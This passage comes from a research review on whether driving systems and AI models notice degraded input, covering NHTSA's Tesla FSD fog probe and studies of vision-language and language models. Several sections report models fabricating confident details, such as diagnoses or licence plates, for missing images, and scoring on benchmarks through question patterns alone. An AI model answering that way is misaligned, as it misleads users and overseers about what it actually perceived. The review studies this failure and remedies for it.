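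Tesla's answers also revealed other crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the warning came too late or not at all. These were fully silent failures because the perception system and its monitor both failed.

On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed investigation covering about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency must complete this step before it can pursue a recall.

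Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection system on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time. "Affected" doesn't necessarily mean "prevented", and the analysis implies that the other six would probably have happened anyway. When NHTSA opened its engineering analysis, it extended its concern to the system both as first deployed and as later updated, and listed six more recent incidents to examine. It did not yet know when the update had reached customers or which cars had it.

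In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla announced a second improvement, "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. If it works as described, it could help where the sensor receives enough light from the scene but the processing loses it in the glare. It seems less likely to help in dense fog or dust, where much of the light from the car ahead never reaches the camera.

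The documents are good evidence that the failure occurs, but nine crashes can't establish its rate. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many times cars met poor visibility and how many of those times the system gave a timely warning. The true number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling had prevented it from consistently identifying all such crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

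### What the regulator wants to know

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2 letter to Tesla, contains 24 requests, and answers to many of them would supply the missing figures. For two versions of the detection software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", the agency asks for the numbers of correct and false alarms and of correct and missed detections. It also asks for the cutoff point and the number of training examples that show fog, glare or dust. Researchers report these quantities for input monitors, but Tesla's figures would come from a product on public roads.

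NHTSA also asks how long passes between an obscured area coming into view and the system recognizing it, between recognition and the alert, and between the alert and FSD disengaging. AUROC measures none of these intervals, which can determine whether a correct warning is useful. Suppose a car is traveling at 30 meters per second, the driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the car by 7 meters per second every second. The car covers 75 meters before the driver brakes and another 64 while stopping, so the alert has to come at least 139 meters, or 4.6 seconds at that speed, before the obstacle. If fog limits visibility to 60 meters, the alert has to respond to the fog itself, because waiting until the obstacle should be visible would leave too little distance to stop.

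The driver also has to notice the alert. In 2024, an update changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks why. It also asks whether changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility caused the system to miss more real hazards. A manufacturer might naturally quiet a warning that annoys its customers, and the temptation could be strong when most alarms are false, as in the previous section's example, where only one in six was real. We can't tell from the letter whether that happened here.

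The letter also lists public statements that might affect how closely drivers pay attention. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realized that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for intervening.

NHTSA's letter requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents. Elon Musk has said that Tesla dropped radar because conflicting data from several sensors confuse the system, according to an article from the Chinese publisher 试驾备忘录 (2026), *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* ("NHTSA investigates FSD's low-visibility crashes: is the lack of radar to blame?"). The experiment by Bijelic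 and colleagues gives this argument some support, since a corrupted channel severely harmed a network that fused features, but it also showed that a change in training could repair most of the harm. Without radar, the system also can't detect a blinded camera by checking whether the two sensors disagree.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to September 23, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash, the driver alerts and the reduction of false alarms. The case still appears to be open as of December 2026. The article from 试驾备忘录, published on December 5, treats the investigation as continuing and mentions neither a recall nor a closure. It is labeled as AI-generated from public information, so it is weak evidence about the current status.

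### When the system rejects too much

A system can also fail by being too cautious. Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 that an eye-screening system in Thai clinics rejected about a fifth of images as too poor to grade. A system able to recognize bad inputs should reject unreadable images, which is much safer than confidently grading them as healthy, but the patient then gets no result.

Suppose a clinic photographs the eyes of 1,000 patients once each, 100 of whom have an eye disease, and the system rejects a fifth of the pictures regardless of who is ill. About 20 of the people with the disease leave without a diagnosis. If the clinic retakes every rejected picture and half of the second attempts succeed, that number falls to about ten. But the rejections may not be random. A cataract clouds the photograph as well as the patient's vision, so some of the patients whose pictures are rejected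 may be among those who most need an examination. Retaking the picture won't help them, nor will it help if the problem is the lighting in the room and nobody changes it.

Accuracy on the accepted images doesn't reflect this problem. A clinic could raise that figure simply by rejecting more images, so anyone evaluating such a system also needs the rejection rate and a record of what happened to the patients whose images it rejected. The right threshold depends on what happens after a rejection. Rejecting a fifth of the images is tolerable if a specialist next door can read them, but if the nearest specialist is hours away, it may be better for the system to give a provisional answer with a clear warning.

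### What to do with a warning

A clinic can usually wait for a better picture, but a car on a motorway has to act within seconds. Kees and colleagues distinguish two ways of continuing after a fault. A fail-operational system keeps its full function, typically by switching to a backup that the fault doesn't affect, such as a lidar when the camera image is unusable. A fail-degraded system continues with reduced function. The remaining option is to stop, but stopping in a traffic lane in fog is itself dangerous.

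The mildest responses come before the journey or early in it. Bajpayee suggests that a car could not engage its automated driving when too much of the view is blocked, or could prompt the owner to clean the lens or windshield. These responses suit dirt, which stays until someone removes it. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes anything the vehicle can clear itself, such as rain that the wipers remove or darkness that the headlights overcome.

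Slowing down is the simplest response to conditions that can't be wiped off a sensor, because it makes every later response easier. With the same driver and brakes as before, a car can stop within 60 meters of visibility at speeds up to about 59 kilometers per hour. If the car brakes for itself and needs only one second to react, the limit rises to 82 kilometers per hour. 试驾备忘录 reports that FSD version 15, released in November 2026, changed the car's speed control in bad weather. The system must still recognize bad weather before it can slow down for it.

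A system can also accept more of one kind of error to reduce another. The detector of Kees and colleagues is a fail-degraded system of this kind, because its quality-dependent threshold accepts more false detections in order to miss fewer pedestrians. They argue that hitting an unprotected person is worse than being hit from behind after needless braking, since the car's body protects the people inside. In poor images, the YOLO detector's few detections were nearly always correct, so there was room to accept weaker ones. The share of pedestrians found rose in 377 images, while the share of detections that were correct fell in only 25.

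Trading precision for recall would be harder to justify with the second detector, DETR. Even with the original fixed threshold, on average only 37% of its reports per image were correct. An emergency brake that acted on every such report would be unusable. Favoring recall is sensible only if the detector is precise enough to tolerate more false reports, or if another sensor checks the additional reports before the car brakes.

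Switching to another sensor preserves the most function, provided that the other sensor still works and the system stops using the bad one. In a network that fuses features from several sensors, a warning about the camera has no effect unless the designers have given the network a way to ignore that channel. They could also run a separate lidar detector and use only its output while the camera is impaired. Either way, the warning has to identify the bad sensor, for example by reporting that the left half of the front camera is covered rather than only that something is unusual.

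The last option is to hand control to a person. Kees and colleagues note that safety assessments of partially automated cars can treat missed pedestrians as negligible, because the driver has to be able to brake. FSD is a partially automated system, and the crashes under investigation call that assumption into question. A driver who has watched the system work for hours may be slow to notice when it fails, and fog that blocks the camera's view also makes it harder for the driver to see. NHTSA has asked Tesla what drivers may do with their hands while FSD is engaged, and how this affects their ability to take over when visibility drops.

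## Do vision-language models know when they cannot see?

The perception systems covered so far output labels, boxes and numbers. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words, so it could write that the picture is too dark to read. Researchers have tested whether such models do this when given damaged images, black images or no image.

### From image patches to words

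A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words represented as lists of numbers. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way of adding vision. An image encoder computes features for each small patch of the picture, and a learned projection maps those features into the space the language model uses for words. The resulting image tokens go before the question, and the language model processes them all as one sequence.

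Such a model offers two kinds of confidence. Verbalized confidence is a number the model writes when a user asks how sure it is, and the model generates that number in the same way as any other text. Internal confidence is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, averages it over the T tokens of the answer:

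$$c_{\mathrm{int}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_{<t} the tokens before it, and x the image and question. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.98, its internal confidence is 0.94. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can instead compare the probabilities of the option letters, which gives the same kind of number as a classifier's softmax confidence. Anyone can ask for verbalized confidence, but internal confidence requires access to token probabilities, which many proprietary services don't provide.

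### A stated confidence of about 0.9 in every condition

In July 2026, Ferdous tested two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, on 100 photographs of food with four possible labels each. The photographs were either clean or had one of six kinds of damage that phone cameras produce, at three strengths. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. SmolVLM usually gave no number when asked for its confidence.

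The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated Qwen2-VL's right answers from its wrong ones, measured by error-detection AUROC.

| Condition | Wrong answers out of 100 | Verbalized | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong tilt | 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate darkness | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
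| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe darkness | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Internal confidence was a much better guide to errors than stated confidence until the pictures became very dark. Accuracy then fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing, but stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and internal confidence by only 0.06. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42 in the same condition, and its internal confidence was barely better than chance at identifying the errors (0.54).

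The sample is very small. With one wrong answer, an AUROC of 0.92 means only that about 92% of the right answers had higher confidence than the wrong one. Ferdous describes the difference between the two signals as statistically robust in four conditions, but at least three of those had just one error each. The rows with 7 to 13 errors are better evidence, and they all show a difference in the same direction. The collapse in darkness is based on many more errors and occurred in both models.

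Temperature scaling failed here for the same reason it fails in classifiers. In a separate run, a temperature fitted on clean images cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean images but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe darkness.

Larger proprietary models had already shown similar overconfidence in 2025. Ferdous reports that Borszukovszki and colleagues tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with noise, blur or JPEG compression. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose with the severity of the damage, and the models remained overconfident throughout. The researchers could measure only verbalized confidence because they had no access to token probabilities. Models that refused to answer more often were better calibrated. Ferdous could not test this effect because every question in that study required a choice.

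### Fog measured in meters

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added an option to decline and replaced the usual severity levels with a physical scale. They estimated the distance z of every point in 1,000 COCO photographs, then added fog with the formula

$$I = J\,t + B\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-3.912\,z/V}$$

J is the original brightness of a point, B is the brightness of the fog, and V is the visibility, the distance at which a black object keeps 2% of its contrast. Unlike the fog in ImageNet-C, this fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. At 13.8 meters, the typical distance in these photographs, an object keeps 42% of its contrast when visibility is 62.5 meters, 3% when it is 15.6 meters and 0.1% when it is 7.8 meters.

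Five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters had to identify the object inside a red box, again from four options. The researchers drew the box after adding the fog, so it was always visible. The models stayed close to their fog-free accuracy down to a visibility of 62.5 meters, but by 12 to 16 meters they had lost half of their advantage over guessing. The table shows the results at 1.95 meters, where the photographs contain no usable information.

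| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 1.95 m | Internal confidence | Verbalized confidence | Chose "I cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 93% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 100% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.38 | – | 100% |

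Four of the five models were still confident. Qwen3-VL-2B's two confidences were almost the same on a plain gray image (0.82 and 0.90), so its usual 0.9 is no evidence that it could see anything. Telling it to give a low number if the image was unclear didn't help, and its stated confidence in the thickest fog then averaged 0.96. Only Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence fell noticeably.

The last column, which looks much better, comes from a second version of the prompt that added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". At 7.8 meters, the four confident models chose this option for 85% to 97% of questions. They started choosing it more often at about the same visibility as their accuracy fell, or slightly earlier. The option gives the models a label for unreadable images, which an ordinary classifier lacks.

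However, the remedy's success depends on the option's wording and the model. When the option was just "I don't know", Qwen3-VL-2B chose it for only 53% of questions at 7.8 meters. SmolVLM2 chose the longer version for 96% of the clean photographs, so it is useless as a warning from that model.

The form of the question mattered even more. When Fauzan and Surya asked whether the object in the box was a particular thing, such as a dog, the models answered "No" to almost everything in thick fog. The four confident models had an internal confidence of 0.92 to 1.00 and rarely used the option to decline. "No" is perhaps defensible if the question means "Is a dog visible?", but someone who wants to know whether a dog is there would get a confident wrong answer.

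Fauzan and Surya also estimated the visibility that would reduce contrast as much as each of ImageNet-C's five fog levels: about 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 meters. All the models stayed within five percentage points of their clean accuracy at those levels, so a test with standard benchmark fog would not have revealed the failure. The distances could all be off by a common factor, but that would not change the order in which accuracy and confidence fall.

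### When damage raises accuracy

SmolVLM2's accuracy rose from 0.85 on clean photographs to 0.89 under light ImageNet-C fog. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, examined such gains in 13 models under 19 kinds of corruption. They selected 849 multiple-choice questions on which corruption tended to change models' answers, so answers changed more often than they would on ordinary questions.

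Mild corruption sometimes improved accuracy, but every model's average accuracy across all corruptions fell, by 4 to 11.5 percentage points. Corruption made a wrong answer right in 4.8% of all cases and a right answer wrong in 12%.

A model's accuracy can rise without it reading the image any better. For example, a model might get 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right. If slight damage to the images makes it change 5% of its right answers, it loses 30. Its wrong answers are less stable, so it might change 30% of those, or 120. If it switches at random among the other three options, 40 of these become right, and accuracy rises from 60% to 61%.

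The model's confidence gave little warning when an answer changed from right to wrong. The averages that Sui and colleagues report imply that confidence before and after such a change averaged about 84%. Confidence fell by about two points when an answer stayed right and by less than one when it stayed wrong, whereas a useful warning signal would fall more for wrong answers.

### Predicting the effect of damage

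A model might be better at predicting its accuracy on a type of image than at judging whether a single answer is correct. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked 27 open and 6 proprietary models to predict their own accuracy. For each level of damage, a model received three example questions with damaged images and estimated how many of 100 such questions it would answer correctly. Kim and Moon then compared the predicted drop in accuracy with the actual drop. Their baseline was the average drop of the other open models, a forecast that uses no knowledge of the model itself.

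Nearly all of the 25 open models that could be scored on blur and occlusion predicted that their accuracy would fall, but 23 predicted too large a drop under blur and 18 did under occlusion. They often predicted zero accuracy, whereas actual accuracy on multiple-choice questions falls only to the level of guessing. When pictures had more objects to count, all 27 models predicted too small a drop.

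This contrasts oddly with the small models that stated 90% confidence in the dark. The comparison is loose because the models were different, but it suggests that a model can take account of damage when asked about the images, then ignore it when rating an answer it has just given.

The best proprietary models made much better predictions than the average open model. Across blur, JPEG compression, occlusion and noise, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted drops that were 2 and 3 points further from the truth than the reference was, while the average open model's were 15 points further. But neither did better than the reference, so their predictions could rest on general knowledge of what is hard for such models.

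The newest models also misjudge their own accuracy on undamaged images. Across 11 kinds of visual task, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated their accuracy by 12 and 18 points, while the open models overestimated theirs by 12 on average. GPT-6.1 Terra estimated 86% overall and scored 87%, but its lowest estimate was for finding small details in large images, where it scored 94%.

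Internal confidence again carried information that the stated predictions lacked. Kim and Moon removed the difficulty that all models share, then measured how closely each signal followed a model's own strengths and weaknesses across the 11 kinds of task. The correlation for internal confidence was 0.78 in GPT-6 Luna and 0.49 in GPT-6.1 Terra, while for the stated predictions it was −0.03 and −0.45. Correlations over 11 points are noisy, but the open models showed the same pattern on average. In the 16 open models that use fewer image tokens at lower resolution, internal confidence also weakly followed each model's own loss of accuracy as resolution fell (0.23).

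The models made these forecasts on request and for batches of images, so the forecasts don't show whether a frontier model would volunteer a warning about a single bad photograph.

### No image at all

A missing image should be the easiest fault to notice, because the input contains no image tokens. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models without any pictures. They counted a response as a mirage if it described visual details without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the image was missing.

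The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. With no other instructions, they produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions like those evaluators commonly use, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. The invented details included license plate numbers and expiration dates. When asked repeatedly to diagnose nonexistent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than it gave a normal result or no diagnosis. Some of those diseases, such as heart attack and melanoma, need urgent treatment. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming report with no sign that anything went wrong.

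Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. Four frontier models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on six standard benchmarks when the images were removed. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On new questions, it outscored all the frontier models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10%.

When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy dropped on all three benchmarks. They suggest that the model has two modes, a cautious one for guessing and another that exploits hidden patterns in the questions. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy, which suggests that memorized patterns are part of the explanation. An instruction to guess may make the prompt less like the questions the model saw in training. The researchers acknowledge that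 they haven't identified the mechanism.

Models behave similarly on driving questions. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on road images with 15 kinds of corruption, then replaced the images with black ones. On questions about how nearby objects were moving, with three options each, GPT-4o got 59.0% right with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. LLaVA-1.5 got 50% right with either. The larger Qwen2-VL model fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, so some models did depend on the picture.

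The questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the image, which is often enough for a plausible guess. People who answered the same kinds of question did much worse when the images were corrupted, while most of the models' performance hardly changed. A model's performance can stay stable because it isn't using the image, rather than because it is robust.

The models could recognize some of the damage when asked about it. LLaVA-1.5's smaller version identified the type of weather corruption about 70% of the time, yet LLaVA-1.5 kept answering "going ahead" whatever the picture showed. GPT-4o's accuracy on dark images fell by 13 points when the question mentioned the darkness. Xie and colleagues found more uncertainty in models' answers to such questions, including statements that the image didn't allow an answer, so part of the fall in accuracy may be appropriate caution.

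### Why training allows mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the training objective. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer A, given a question Q and an image V. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is exactly

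$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

H is entropy, so the formula measures how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely given the question, and the image always settles the answer, the reduction is 1 bit. If the wording instead makes "no" 90% likely, the reduction is 0.47 bits. The more predictable the answers are from the text, the less a model loses by ignoring the image.

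Ordinary training data also pair each question with the right image. The loss doesn't depend on what the model does with a blank or mismatched image, so nothing teaches it to decline to answer. This explains why training permits mirages, but doesn't prove that a particular model will produce them.

### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model may represent internally that evidence is missing even when its answer doesn't mention it. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested this with 1,404 pairs of items, each item a simulated physics video with a question. One item in each pair is answerable. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before an unpredictable motion ends, or the question is faulty.

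Sixteen models received ordinary prompts that didn't mention declining to answer. GPT-5 Pro declined 24% of the time when a wall hid the outcome and 0.4% of the time when the video stopped too early. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 11% and 6.5% of the time in the same two cases. The models were typically about four times as likely to decline when the fault was in the question, such as asking about a ball of a color that wasn't in the video.

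The models declined to answer much more often when a prompt told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of declining rose from 30% to 83% over all the unanswerable cases, while its refusals on answerable ones rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. The models evidently had some ability to recognize missing evidence but didn't use that ability by default.

Linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B support this. A probe trained to tell complete videos from ones that stopped early could also tell clear views from views blocked by a wall, with an AUROC of 0.88. A probe trained on the blocked views and tested on the videos that stopped early had an AUROC of 0.76. A probe that had only learned what a wall looks like would not transfer like this. The scores barely changed when Pramono and colleagues used only cases in which the model had answered confidently despite the missing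 evidence. All the scores are slightly inflated because the researchers reported whichever layer worked best on the test videos.

The researchers tested whether this information can affect the answer by adding the "evidence is missing" direction to the model's activations while it answered questions about complete videos. Refusals rose from 11% to 54% with the prompt that allowed "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% with the ordinary prompt. The information can therefore affect the answer, but the ordinary prompt seems to block it in this model. Another model, LLaVA-Video, showed no such block.

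Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for mirages in two open models that did receive an image. They labeled a response a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. A linear probe identified these responses with 72% accuracy in one model and 61% in the other, where guessing would give 50%. Using the difference between the activations for two matched responses raised accuracy to 92% and 77%, but a working system would usually have only one response to judge.

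The label is also indirect. If the question makes the answer obvious, a model that examined the image carefully would give the same answer without the image. This result is weaker evidence of hidden awareness than the results from the physics videos, where the researchers controlled what was visible.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Writing out its reasoning might help a model notice that the evidence is poor. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) tested this with conflicting evidence in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*. Each question came with a video, a sound recording and a text that depicted the same thing, such as a barking dog. They then replaced one, two or all three with material about something else. When all three were replaced, human judges considered about 98% of the questions unanswerable, but no model declined to answer more than 82% of them.

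Step-by-step prompting pushed internal confidence close to 100% in six of the eight models where it could be measured, however much of the material was replaced. With everything replaced, Qwen3o-Instruct's confidence rose from about 80% to 100%. This is probably because the model's written reasoning already contains an answer, which makes the matching final letter almost certain. The letter's probability then reflects the reasoning more than the evidence.

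Prompting for step-by-step reasoning brought eight of ten models closer to the human rates of declining to answer. Much of that improvement came from fewer needless refusals when some of the material was still sound. On the worst inputs, the prompting often made results worse. When all the material was replaced, Gemini 2.0 declined 81% of the time without it and 51% with it. Al Nazi and colleagues replaced material with clear but wrong content, so their results may not apply to fog or noise.

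Reasoning had mixed effects on the physics videos too. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 4 to 13 percentage points more often. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL declined less often than the standard version. In 24% of the sampled cases where it answered but should have declined, its written reasoning included doubts that its final answer left out.

### Checking the image or training the model

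One remedy is an external input monitor. The monitor in *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) uses a separate, unmodified vision network to compare the question with the image, and withholds the answer if they don't match. Fourteen models had mirage rates of 57% to 75% on inputs from ten domains, and the check reduced the rate to 7.5%. It sorted inputs into relevant, unrelated, and blank or noisy images with 83.5% accuracy.

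Ahmed and colleagues instead trained the models themselves to decline. They first taught each model to match questions with the right images. They then showed it each question with the proper image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and trained it to decline in the last three cases. In 15 trained versions of ten open models, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

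After the training, blank images no longer produced any mirages. Most of the remaining mirages came from wrong images of the right kind, such as an X-ray from the wrong study. General training in refusing questions didn't have this effect, so the improvement seems to come from the examples with blank and wrong images. The training didn't include real photographs that were too dark or foggy to read, and a model that learns to decline questions about blank images may still answer confidently about those.

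The trained models also declined some questions they should have answered. Four training runs of the same model, differing only in random seed, gave false refusal rates of 3.5% to 25%. If 100 of 10,000 images were blank or wrong, such a model would also refuse to answer questions on roughly 350 to 2,500 of the 9,900 good ones.

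## Do language models notice when their text input is damaged or wrong?

A vision-language model uses a language model to write its answers, so some of its failures on bad images may have little to do with vision. Text-only tests can help separate these failures from visual ones. The tests cover three distinct kinds of bad input.

Garbled text contains typing errors, missing words or stray sentences, like the output of a poor scan or a speech transcript. It is the closest equivalent of a blurred photograph, because the damage is obvious to a reader and the right answer often stays the same.

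Text can also be fluent but false. If a medical note gives a dose of 50 mg where the doctor wrote 5 mg, no misspelling or odd grammar reveals the error, so a reader can catch it only by comparing the note with other information. The nearest equivalent in vision is a camera knocked out of alignment, which still takes sharp pictures but shows objects in the wrong place.

In the third case, every word is legible and true, but the text leaves out information needed to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram. The question can't be answered because the owner doesn't give the dog's weight. This is like a clear photograph in which a wall hides the object.

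### Garbled text

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged the prompts given to five open language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The prompts were science questions, commonsense questions and questions about a short passage. An algorithm deleted words, replaced them with function words such as "the", shuffled letters inside words or inserted irrelevant sentences. It didn't alter the answer options or the words in each passage that contained the answer, so the correct answers stayed the same.

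The models still answered many damaged prompts correctly, but accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. Deleting or replacing words reduced accuracy the most, and inserting irrelevant sentences reduced it the least.

A linear probe could tell damaged prompts from clean ones almost perfectly from the earliest layers, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. Garg and Beck trained another probe to predict whether the model would answer a damaged prompt wrongly. It read only the output of the model's first processing block, before the model had written anything, and its AUROC averaged 0.78. If a system flagged the 10% of prompts with the highest predicted risk, 58% to 77% of the flagged prompts would lead to wrong answers, but the system would catch only 16% to 33% of all failures.

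Some of this success may come from detecting how badly a prompt is damaged, because the 0.78 pools all levels of damage. Suppose half the prompts have light damage and 20% of those fail, while the other half have heavy damage and 80% fail. A probe that could only tell light damage from heavy would reach an AUROC of 0.80 without distinguishing which lightly damaged prompts will fail. Garg and Beck controlled for severity in small models they trained on number sequences. At a fixed level of damage, the similarity between a model's activations for the damaged and clean versions predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.95. But that comparison needs the clean version, which a system in use doesn't have.

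Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, also held the level of damage fixed. They swapped letters in school arithmetic problems and gave them to two ordinary language models and two diffusion language models. An ordinary model writes one token after another, while a diffusion model starts with every position in its answer hidden and fills them in over several steps, beginning with those where its confidence is highest.

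The swapped letters reduced the accuracy of LLaDA, one of the diffusion models, from 56% to 37%, but its internal confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. The table gives the error-detection AUROC of each model's internal confidence.

| Model | Type | Clean problems | Damaged problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Ordinary | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 0.624 | 0.612 |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 0.666 | 0.575 |
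| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 0.565 | 0.540 |

A probe on LLaDA's activations separated damaged problems from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.996. But when the researchers used its score to tell correct answers from wrong ones on damaged problems, the AUROC was only 0.533. They argue that this is inevitable because damage is a property of the question, not of any particular answer. This seems too strong, because a property of the question can still make a wrong answer more likely. A probe trained to predict correctness from the damaged question alone reached 0.647, and one that read the activations for the answer reached 0.720. A simpler explanation is that all the damaged problems had about the same amount of damage, so a damage score had little basis for ranking their answers.

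To find out why confidence stayed high, Yadav and colleagues asked each model to rewrite damaged problems it had answered wrongly, then solve its own rewritten version. LLaDA recovered 74% of the original numbers and LLaMA-3 recovered 69%, and each then solved about 23% of the problems. Although the two models repaired the text about equally well, LLaDA had been more confident in its original answers. Its confidence averaged 0.983 on wrong answers and 0.986 on right ones, compared with 0.887 and 0.901 for LLaMA-3.

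The researchers conclude that only the ordinary model's confidence reflects the fact that the problem needed repair. They say LLaDA turns the damaged problem into a coherent one, and its confidence measures how well the answer fits that version, even if the user asked something else.

The difference between the two types of model is less certain than this suggests. LLaMA-3's gap between right and wrong answers is also small, at 0.014, and its lead over LLaDA in AUROC on damaged problems was not statistically significant. LLaMA-3 assigned more than 95% confidence to 2.4% of its errors on clean problems and 2.2% on damaged ones, so its lower confidence may be a general feature of the model and not a response to damage.

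Agreement between repeated answers predicted whether LLaDA was correct better than any signal the researchers measured from a single answer. When LLaDA answered each damaged problem eleven times, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.842. With only one extra answer, the AUROC was 0.711.

### Errors planted in fluent text

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, generated 500 arithmetic problems from templates, each with two to four steps. The model received the earlier steps already worked out, presented as its own previous replies, and had to continue. The researchers also made 900 altered versions, in which they replaced the result of one step with a wrong one and recalculated any later steps from it. For example, if the first step multiplied 3 boxes by 4 pens, the altered reply might give 13 pens, and a second step that removed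 2 pens would then give 11. In other versions, the altered step used the wrong operation, unit or percentage, or its result was ten times too large.

The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, running one of them both with and without a mode that writes out its reasoning first. In every case, a linear probe detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98. Its AUROC stayed above 0.91 on kinds of error that were missing from its training data, so it had learned something more general than what each kind of error looks like.

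The same probe could not predict whether a planted error would turn a right final answer into a wrong one. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, about the same as guessing.

The models' replies gave no warning either. In standard mode, none of the 258 replies examined from each model contained any hedging. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models used only two values, at opposite ends of the scale, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both.

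Goel and colleagues also tried using the probe to trigger corrections. In one method, whenever the probe fired, the model redid the previous step and the suspect result was replaced. This reduced the share of altered problems on which the probe fired from 96–100% to 32–39%. Accuracy didn't improve by a similar amount, so the information the probe reads may not be what leads the model to a wrong answer.

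The setting covers only small models and templated arithmetic, which is far more regular than a real document. A model can also check arithmetic using the text alone, because the calculation and its wrong result appear side by side. A false date in a news report may contradict nothing the model has learned, in which case a probe would find no sign of error in its activations.

The failure to predict wrong answers is also based on few cases. In standard mode, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems, so most answers would have been wrong even without a planted error. The result for written reasoning is even harder to interpret, because accuracy fell from 28% to 1% on altered problems in reasoning mode, but also from 29% to 13% on unaltered ones. The replies averaged only 90 tokens, which is very short for written reasoning, so a length limit may have cut some of them off.

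### False premises and a confidence of 99

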